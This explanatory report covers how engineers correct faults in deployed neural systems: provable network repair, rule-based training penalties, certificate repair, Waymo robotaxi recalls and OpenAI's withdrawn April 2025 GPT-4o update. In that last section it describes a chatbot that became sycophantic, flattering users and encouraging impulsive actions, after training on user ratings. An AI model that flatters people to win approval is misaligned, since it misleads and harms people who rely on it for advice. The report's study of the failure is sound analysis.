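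Researchers could also reproduce all the failures in these experiments at will. To apply ReGuard to a failure found in use, engineers would have to recreate the conditions and run an alternative program that handles them better. This is often possible in computer networking, which has decades of good hand-written programs to choose from. There may be no such program for a car that meets an object nobody had considered, so a person would have to decide what the car should have done.

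## Experiments that change the network instead

An override rule needs a condition that someone can write down. An engineer may recognise a bad traffic-light decision on sight but be unable to specify every arrangement of cars that leads to one. A rule also has to run at every step for as long as the network is in use, because it leaves the network's error in place. Engineers can avoid these drawbacks by changing the weights so that the network makes the right choice itself.

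The network uses the same weights for every input, so correcting its behaviour in one situation can also change it in others, as happened when Hè and colleagues fine-tuned Sage.

### Calculating the smallest repair

Network repair means changing a trained network's weights to correct specified errors while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, show why this is difficult with a tiny network that has one input, x. For inputs between 0 and 2, its output is

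N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The neuron that computes x − 1 stays off until x reaches 1, so the output is −x for inputs up to 1 and −1 for larger ones. Suppose an engineer doubles this neuron's weight on x to raise the output at 1.5. The neuron then computes 2x − 1, and the output at 1.5 rises from −1 to 0.5. But the neuron now switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, so the output at 0.75 also rises, from −0.75 to −0.25. In a large network, one changed weight can switch many neurons on or off, which makes exact repair of even a single layer NP-hard.

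Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by running two copies of the network. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines only which neurons are on. The other, the value channel, uses those on/off settings to compute the output, and the repair changes only its weights. Because the settings stay fixed, the output changes in proportion to any change in one layer's weights. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can then find the smallest repair to that layer or prove that none exists.

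Suppose the output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it is now −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it is now −1. Let a be the change in the weight inside ReLU(x) and b the change in the weight inside ReLU(x − 1). The new outputs are

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a and N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b.

The requirement at 0.5 means a must be at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, the requirement at 1.5 means b must be at least 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13. These values give the smallest repair, with outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

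The smallest change in weights may not produce the smallest change in behaviour. This repair alters the output for every input between 0 and 2, including 0.25, where it falls from −0.25 to −0.4. It also creates a jump that the original network did not have. As x passes 1, the output goes from −1.6 to about −0.47. In a controller, a tiny sensor error near such a point could cause a large change in the action. Engineers can add constraints to protect particular answers, but they have to know which answers to protect.

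The method also works for whole ranges of inputs. Suppose the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. In this range, the output consists of two straight segments that meet at x = 1, so checking both ends of each segment is enough. The smallest repair is a = −0.2, and these four checks prove that it works for every x in the range.

### Provable repair and fine-tuning compared

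Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on three networks. One recognises objects in photographs but misclassified most of a set of 752 unusual photographs. Another reads handwritten digits but usually fails when fog obscures them. The third advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and in some situations it broke a safety requirement. They compared their repairs with fine-tuning.

| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
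|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on ordinary photographs | 5.3 points | 13.4 or 15.4 points |
| Accuracy lost on clear digits | 2.4 or 5.9 points | 3.2 or 31.4 points |
| Accuracy gained on new foggy digits | 42.9 or 46.0 points | 60.0 or 37.7 points |
| Correct aircraft decisions broken, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |
| New faulty aircraft decisions corrected, out of 5,466 | 5,176 | 5,250 |

Two figures in a cell come from repairs to different layers or from different fine-tuning settings. On foggy digits, fine-tuning with a low learning rate, which makes each adjustment small, gained more accuracy than provable repair and lost little. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate did far more damage. Fine-tuning can therefore work well, but engineers may have to try many settings, and a good repair may still exist after an attempt fails.

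The aircraft result also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Gentler versions each changed a single layer and stopped when accuracy on reserved examples began to fall. They broke fewer than 1% of the correct decisions, and those that changed either of the last two layers corrected all 5,466 new faulty ones. But the gentler versions still got 10 to 50 of the sampled repair points wrong, while provable repair got every one right.

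Provable repair took 21 seconds on the aircraft network. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, an earlier exact method by Goldberger and colleagues had repaired only three points on such a network after several days. The guarantee covers only ten flat slices through a space of five input quantities, but the network could still break the safety requirement elsewhere, as it did at 290 of the test points.

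### Repairs to larger networks

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image-recognition networks with 8 to 249 layers. For each repair, the study measured the share of the network's errors it corrected and the share of all test images that were regressions, meaning the network classified them correctly before the repair and wrongly afterwards.

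Regressions can look less important than they are because they are reported as a percentage of all test images, while corrections are reported as a percentage of the network's errors. One method corrected 36.49% of a network's errors and caused regressions on 12.39% of images. That network had misclassified about 3,446 of 10,000 test images, so the repair fixed about 1,257 errors and introduced about 1,239 new ones, leaving almost as many errors as before.

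Methods that retrained or fine-tuned the whole network corrected 14.82% of errors on average, compared with 7.32% for methods that changed selected neurons and 5.99% for those that targeted particular layers. The whole-network methods also caused the most regressions, on 1.94% of images. A repair corrected more than 5% of errors without lowering overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases. Results were worse for larger networks. One method corrected over 70% of errors in the 8-layer network but only 2.62% in a 69-layer one, and it reduced the accuracy of the 249-layer network by more than 10%.

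Newer methods do better on some large networks. *RepTran* (2026) repairs image-processing transformers, which are the same type of network behind most language models. It corrected up to 95.2% of errors and broke at most 5.7% of correct answers. But it broke more correct answers than methods that chose weights at random, so the trade-off between fixing errors and preserving correct answers remained. Guarantees are harder to extend to such networks. *WARP* (2026) notes that provable repair of transformers has focused on the final layer, which leaves few weights to adjust.

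A single, well-defined fault may be easier to correct than a collection of unrelated errors. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited networks that contained planted flaws. It removed all 16 flaws it had detected, typically by changing three weights, and 14 of the repairs broke no correct decision in a test of about 420,000 requests. A search of about 20 million further requests per repair found that two of these 14 had each broken one decision. The larger search was necessary because regressions can be as rare as the failures engineers miss before release.

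### Putting rules into training

Repair starts from known wrong answers. If engineers can describe the behaviour they want to prevent, they can also write it as a scenario and penalise the network during training whenever it chooses an action the scenario blocks. The scenario doesn't have to run after training.

*Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2022) used one scenario to discourage Aurora from taking too much of a shared connection. If Aurora chose a third consecutive increase in the rate, which the scenario blocked, the program replaced its reward with a fixed penalty. Violations fell from 9–11% of decisions to 0.34%, and Aurora's overall reward was similar. But training took about 40,000 rounds instead of 3,000, and the researchers had to find a suitable penalty by trial and error, which each further rule might also require. They settled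 on 4.5 because penalties below 2 had too little effect and those above 10 interfered with the main task.

Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, made the penalties adjust automatically. They had noticed that even successful networks for the Turtlebot wasted time on pointless turns. They wrote three scenarios to forbid the following behaviour:

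- turning left immediately after turning right, or the reverse
- turning more than 180° in one direction, which takes seven turns of 30° each
- turning when the target is straight ahead and the path is clear

Training counts how often the robot breaks each rule in a run. If C1, C2 and C3 are these counts, the network learns to maximise

α × reward − (λ1C1 + λ2C2 + λ3C3).

Each λ is the weight of one rule. It tends to grow while the robot breaks that rule more often than a chosen limit allows, and to shrink otherwise. The weights and α add up to 1, and α is always at least one half, so the rules together never outweigh the main task. The rules have no effect until the robot has reached its target in more than 60% of its last 100 runs.

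The success rate rose from about 87% to 95%. The three kinds of behaviour occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per run without the rules, and almost never with them. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 100 networks with each method, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. They then took 60 networks of each kind, all with success rates above 85%, and used a verifier to check whether any input would make them break a rule.

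| | Trained without rules | Trained with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Turning back and forth | 60 violate | 22 violate, 38 comply |
| Turning more than 180° | 51 violate, 9 undecided | 41 comply, 19 undecided |
| Turning when the path is clear | 60 violate | 9 violate, 34 comply, 17 undecided |

Training made the networks much more reliable but did not guarantee that they would follow the rules. Some of the violations may involve inputs that the robot would never receive. An engineer who needs certainty could keep the same scenarios running after training to block the remaining violations, which would be rare.

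Both experiments still required someone to write the rules. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, propose that people only label examples of good and bad decisions instead. An algorithm then learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, that tells the two apart. Engineers can inspect and correct the tree before they retrain the network. During retraining, the program reduces the reward for each decision the tree classifies as bad. With a setting of 0.1, for example, a reward of 10 becomes 1, and −10 becomes −100.

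| | Bad decision | Reduction in its frequency | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Lowers its rate in near-perfect conditions | About 60% | Up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | Gives green to empty lanes while others are jammed | 89.4% | About 11% per run |
| The game Snake | Turns away from an apple with no obstacle nearby | 93% | About 1% |

Aurora and the traffic-light controller performed as well as before or better, while the Snake player's average reward fell by about 1.5%. The trees were also fairly readable. For instance, Aurora's tree had learned thresholds close to the one that separated good network conditions from bad in the labels.

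That threshold was available because Carmel and Katz had labelled the examples with explicit criteria. An engineer could have turned the same criteria directly into an override rule. The experiments therefore do not test the most useful case, where people can recognise a bad decision but not define it, and their labels may be inconsistent. The penalty multiplies the existing reward, so it has almost no effect on a bad decision whose reward is close to zero.

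### Repairing a safety proof around a new obstacle

Sometimes the network has not changed but the environment has, so an earlier proof of safety no longer holds. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, study obstacles that appear after release. Their proofs use a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system and meets three conditions:

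- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- From any state that is not unsafe, the controller's next step leads to a state where B is at most λ times its current value, for a constant λ between 0 and 1.

If B is zero or negative now, λB is too, so B must also be zero or negative after the next step. The system can therefore never reach an unsafe state.

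For example, suppose a controller halves a robot's distance x from its base at every step. The robot starts at most 1 metre away, and distances of 2 metres or more are unsafe. The function B(x) = x − 1.5 is a barrier certificate with λ = 0.5. Now suppose an obstacle is added between 1.2 and 1.4 metres. The certificate fails because B is negative there, but the robot never enters that range, so replacing the certificate with x − 1.1 restores the proof. If the obstacle is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres instead, a robot that starts at 1 metre moves to 0.5 metres and hits it. No certificate can prove this controller safe, so the controller has to change.

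Lv and colleagues draw a box around the new obstacle and leave the original controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, their method first uses linear programming to change only the last layer of the certificate, which is a neural network. If this fails, the method adjusts the controller too, and as a last resort it retrains both. The method then checks that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system enters or leaves the box.

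The researchers added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated control tasks, and their local repair method restored the proof every time. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded only for the first obstacle in three of the tasks and reached the two-hour time limit in all other cases. Where retraining succeeded, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average, though the individual speed-ups were about 22, 26 and 3.5 times. The first repair in the pendulum task took over 15 minutes, but later ones took less than a minute and a half because they started from the certificate repaired for the previous obstacle.

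After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controllers'. Some loss is probably unavoidable when a system has to go around obstacles. The size of the box also matters. In two tasks, a box 40% smaller than the default left too little room for a repair, while one 40% larger required retraining inside the box.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield. In one task with three obstacles, the shield needed 573 seconds of computation over 200 runs, or about 2.9 seconds per run. The repairs took 96 seconds in total, so the shield would have used more time after about 34 runs. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that a shield is the better choice for an obstacle that will soon disappear.

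Before a repair can begin, the system's sensors have to detect the obstacle, and a person or program has to describe it as a set of unsafe states. The reported times exclude detection. The system also needs another way to stay safe during the repair, such as stopping or switching to a fallback controller. The method cannot help with a failure such as Pensieve's needlessly low video resolution until engineers can express it as a set of states to avoid.

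### Whether training on failures generalises

Engineers want a correction to prevent similar failures, not just the ones they have already seen. This is especially hard in language models, which encounter a far wider range of situations than a congestion controller. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) points out that these models spread information across many weights. Their faults are therefore hard to locate, and a repair may affect unrelated behaviour.

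*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compares several ways of correcting misbehaviour in older versions of Claude. Training on cases that resembled a particular test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training on material about the reasons for good behaviour generalised more widely. A model trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in a test built on fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents that explained how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and why, also helped.

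Such results may not be typical. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that better training material can widen the effect, but developers still have to measure how far it extends.

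A controller such as Aurora cannot take a written explanation as input, so its engineers have to rely on varied examples and well-chosen rewards. They can still use the same kind of check. For instance, if they train the network on failures from sudden drops in capacity, they can test it on failures from random packet loss that they kept out of training. Testing it on more sudden drops instead could make a narrow correction look general.

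## Records of deployed systems: robotaxis and a chatbot

Records of systems in public use are less complete than simulator tests of a correction, in which researchers choose the failures and decide when the test ends. But these records include unplanned failures and continue after the fix. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the leading American robotaxi service, reports safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. OpenAI published two accounts of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days in April 2025.

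### What a robotaxi recall involves

A recall seldom takes a robotaxi off the road, because Waymo owns all the affected cars and can update their software itself. The number of vehicles in a recall includes every vehicle that ran the faulty software, whether or not it malfunctioned. The first four rows below are based on Waymo's filings with NHTSA, and the last two are based on press reports of the filings.

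| Behaviour | Vehicles | First event listed | Fix reached the whole fleet | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Driving into floodwater | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Interim limits only, 20 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
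| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | June 2026, amended 2 July |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | Still in development | 19 November 2026 |
| Moving off after a police signal to stop | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

In three of the six cases, Waymo had finished the update before it filed the recall. The time between the two was longest in the recall over collisions with barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. In the report, Waymo writes that it had already noticed the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. It mentions no limit on the cars in the meantime. The last collision happened on 11 December 2024, partway through the release of the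 final update, when some cars may still have had the old software.

### School buses

The school-bus fault was a regression. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus. Waymo's software had a feature that moves the car if it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

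The older feature started causing harm without anyone editing it, because the predictions it used from another part of the system had changed. The kind of deadlock search Katz recommends would not have revealed this, because the car always had an action available. Engineers would have had to retest the older feature with the new predictions, in a scenario with a stopped school bus.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on, which Waymo later identified as the first known case. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a news report about the Atlanta incident led the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. That month, Waymo's engineers looked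 into an increase in such events and found the cause. A company safety committee decided on 30 October not to wait for the next scheduled release, and a correction reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The correction stopped the system from giving "get out of the way" priority over "stay still for the bus".

Waymo lists 12 traffic citations for this behaviour over about seven weeks, and no collisions. Its chief safety officer later said its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week. If they had at least 2,000 encounters a week that autumn, they received at most about one citation per 1,000 encounters. Citations undercount violations, but a test with a few hundred ordinary encounters could easily have missed the fault.

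The filing mentions no interim limit for school buses either. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses have cameras that record passing cars, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, asked on 24 November whether the company had done so. Violations continued after the update. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that the district was still making the same request two months after the email, when its count had risen to 23.

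At least one of these failures had a different cause, a human fallback overriding the software's correct first decision. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

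In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem. Most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said every car had the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

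The fix may have helped even though most of the violations came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the last citation came up to about four months after it. If violations had continued at the same weekly rate over those six months, about two thirds of them would have come after the fix. A smaller majority would be compatible with a partial improvement, especially if Waymo's cars were also driving more miles. Weekly counts, adjusted for the number of buses the cars met, would show how much the fix helped. But it clearly did not end the behaviour, whatever caused the later cases.

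### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers reached a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and still drove in. The current swept it into a creek. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

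A better flood detector would therefore not have prevented this incident, because the mistake was in how the car responded. This looks like an ideal case for an override rule that stops the car when the water may be impassable, but the rule's condition is hard to define. A rule that applied to every large puddle would leave cars stopped on fast roads in heavy rain, where another driver might hit them from behind, and a camera cannot easily measure the water's depth.

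Waymo narrowed the operating limits instead. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It could do this within hours because it did not have to change how the cars drive. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo would have to amend the filing to describe one.

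The limits failed a month later, on 20 May, when a sudden downpour in Atlanta trapped another empty Waymo car. The company told reporters that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A different Waymo drove a local journalist through flooded roads several times that day and then left her stranded. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, and AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) lists five more cities in Tennessee and Texas where it did the same.

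A weather-based operating limit depends on a forecast, which can be wrong or late. When it is, the car still responds to the water in the same faulty way. Waymo could reduce the risk by pausing service whenever heavy rain is possible, but in some cities it would have to pause often.

In November, several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets during a storm in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and Waymo again paused the service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This may have been a better kind of failure, because a car that blocks a street is usually less dangerous than one that floats away, though it can still hold up an ambulance.

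### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

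In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade said he saw construction signs, lights and police ahead, and the car sped up.

Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days. Waymo's cars all use essentially the same software, so a construction site that misleads one car will probably mislead others that arrive soon afterwards, whereas a second human driver may read the site correctly even if the first did not. The simple calculations for rare failures assume independent trials, but a fleet's failures can be far from independent. A fleet may drive for weeks without an incident and then have seven in a day. Shared software also makes a fast interim limit valuable, because the limit can stop later cars from repeating the first one's mistake.

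Waymo started updating the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote assistants help more. Because Waymo made so many changes at once, outsiders cannot tell which of them worked.

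They did not work well enough. Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to recall documents described in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco briefly drove on the shoulder to try to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

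California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. It said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections for the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states too. On 19 November, it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles but did not yet have a permanent remedy.

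The second series of incidents is the clearest recurrence in Waymo's record, although the underlying fault may differ. Waymo attributes the autumn cases to unusual circumstances. The company had also expanded its service in California in August, so its cars may have met more closures, including more unfamiliar ones. From the outside, the repair seems to have fixed the situations engineers had studied but too few of the others. Waymo could check this by running the June software on recordings of the autumn incidents and comparing its errors with those of the spring version.

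### A police officer out of sight

The recall over hand signals followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. These details come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) on AutoSpies, a site for car enthusiasts. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the main point, that the car obeyed the officer before losing sight of them. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

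An officer's instruction to stop remains valid after the officer is hidden behind a truck. An override rule in Katz's original form, ⟨P, Q, α⟩, cannot represent this if P tests only what the cameras currently show. P would become false as soon as the officer was hidden, and the rule would no longer keep the car stopped.

Because a scenario has states, it can represent an officer's order to stop and wait. It could start in "free" and change to "held" when an officer signals the car to stop. In "held", it would block every action that moves the car into the intersection, whether or not the officer is visible, until the officer signals the car to go. The scenario would also need another way out of "held", because the car would wait forever if the officer left without signaling it to go. A remote assistant could release the car, but the case in Austin shows that an assistant can also make the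 wrong decision.

### Waymo's reply

Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", as quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo also says its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its Safety Impact page lists 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, so its rate is 82% lower. At those rates, its cars had about 180 injury crashes through June 2026, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance.

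The company gives an even larger difference, 95%, for serious crashes. Its earlier figures were similar, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses supported its claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the fleet there also grew. Across Waymo's operations, crashes per million miles are falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

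These results are strong, and they are compatible with the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus and closed-lane cases, so those incidents don't affect a rate based on injuries. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so it can't be used to judge whether Waymo's cars are safer than people there. A fleet can be much safer on average and still have a specific fault that puts children or road workers at risk. Recalls address such faults in cars whose average safety is good enough for them to be on the road.

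Another investigation concerns a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. This compares only their reactions once the child came into view. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA is also investigating how the car was supposed to behave in those conditions.

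### What the filings leave out

The standard recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it empty in its filings on gates, school buses, floods and construction zones. Other parts of the forms contain some clues, but they are rarely enough to tell whether a neural network was at fault.

The school-bus filing is the most informative because it identifies a change in how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's researchers have published neural networks for this task, so a network may well have produced the new predictions. But the harm came from those predictions combined with an older feature, which could have been ordinary code. For the construction zones, Waymo writes that the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Failing to recognise the zone suggests that a network that processes images was involved.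 The wrong priority could have come from a network, a hand-written formula or both.

The remedies are just as hard to classify. The "software update" to make cars stay still for school buses could have been a written rule, a changed number in a planning program or a retrained network. Only the flood limits can be clearly classified, as changes to maps and operating conditions. The recalls therefore cannot show whether rules last longer than retraining.

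These records also offer only mixed evidence on opacity. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind each possible school-bus violation (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The agency requested video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, with further views of the system's perception and planning wherever the behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from these. NHTSA therefore assumed that Waymo can display intermediate results, which would make its system easier to examine than a single network that turns camera images directly into steering. Waymo's engineers also traced the school-bus fault within about a month of the first known case, so any delay caused by opacity was short.

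The filings establish that serious faults reached public roads and that some behaviours returned after a correction. They don't show what share of corrections fail, because a fault that Waymo found in simulation never appears in a recall and a successful correction usually attracts no further attention.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI has disclosed much more about the cause of one failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main language model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI writes that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company treated this as a safety problem because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

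OpenAI adjusts such models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

Changing the weights in a combined reward can make training favour flattery over honesty, even if the signals themselves stay the same. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the reward and user ratings for 30%, the honest answer earns 7.1 points and the flattering one 6.9. At 60% and 40%, the honest answer earns 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2.

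Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results were generally good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in a trial, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, but its pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. It weighed the good results against the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

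The chatbot flattered users often enough that rarity does not explain why the tests missed it. A larger trial would probably have produced the same result with more confidence, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. The testers came closest to finding the problem, but they had no measurement to support their impression.

### From an emergency instruction to a new test

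OpenAI watched the reactions for two days after the release. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The new system prompt served the same purpose as Waymo's interim limits. OpenAI could introduce it quickly without changing any weights, and OpenAI said it reduced much of the harm. But a system prompt is a weaker safeguard than an override rule in ordinary code, which always takes effect when its condition holds, because a language model may follow an instruction in some conversations and not in others.

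Restoring the old model was a more reliable way to undo the regression, and OpenAI could do it because it still had a version it considered acceptable. Waymo could have dealt with the school-bus fault by returning to its software from before August 2025, but it would have lost every other improvement made since then. Going back is less useful when a fault has been present from the beginning, and no earlier version of Waymo's software is known to have handled the flooded road in San Antonio correctly.

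OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let some users try new versions before the general release. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives results from the new sycophancy test, on which lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early measurements from real conversations, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users than the most recent GPT-4o, which came after the rollback. The rollback had therefore removed the sudden increase in sycophancy but left a good deal of it, which further training reduced.

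Other researchers have found that the problem extends beyond one update or company. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A trial that asks users which version they prefer can therefore favour the more sycophantic one.

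## What happens as hand-written rules accumulate

Waymo and OpenAI do not publish the rules inside their systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether each correction is harder to add than the last. There is a longer record for expert systems, which companies and hospitals used in the 1980s and 1990s. These programs made decisions with hundreds or thousands of hand-written if-then rules, and some grew for years.

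### XCON and the cost of changing rules

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from so many components that most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. An expert system called XCON, originally R1, worked out how to put each one together. The program took a customer's order and produced diagrams of the configuration (McDermott, 1980, *R1*).

In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), Soloway, Bachant and Jensen report that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. DEC therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to write XCON's successor in it.

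Wright (1993) reports that the most serious drawback to emerge after deployment was the effort needed to keep the rules up to date, consistent and valid. Yen, Juang and MacGregor write in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that large sets of rules are hard to modify partly because developers usually do not specify clearly what each rule is for.

Rules in such a system also depend on each other's results. In an invented example, one rule adds an interface board whenever an order includes a disk drive, another adds a second cabinet when the boards fill the first, and a third chooses longer cables if there are two cabinets. DEC then introduces a drive that needs no board, and a developer changes the first rule. Some orders now get one cabinet instead of two, and therefore shorter cables. The rule about cables does not mention drives, so the developer may not think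 to check it.

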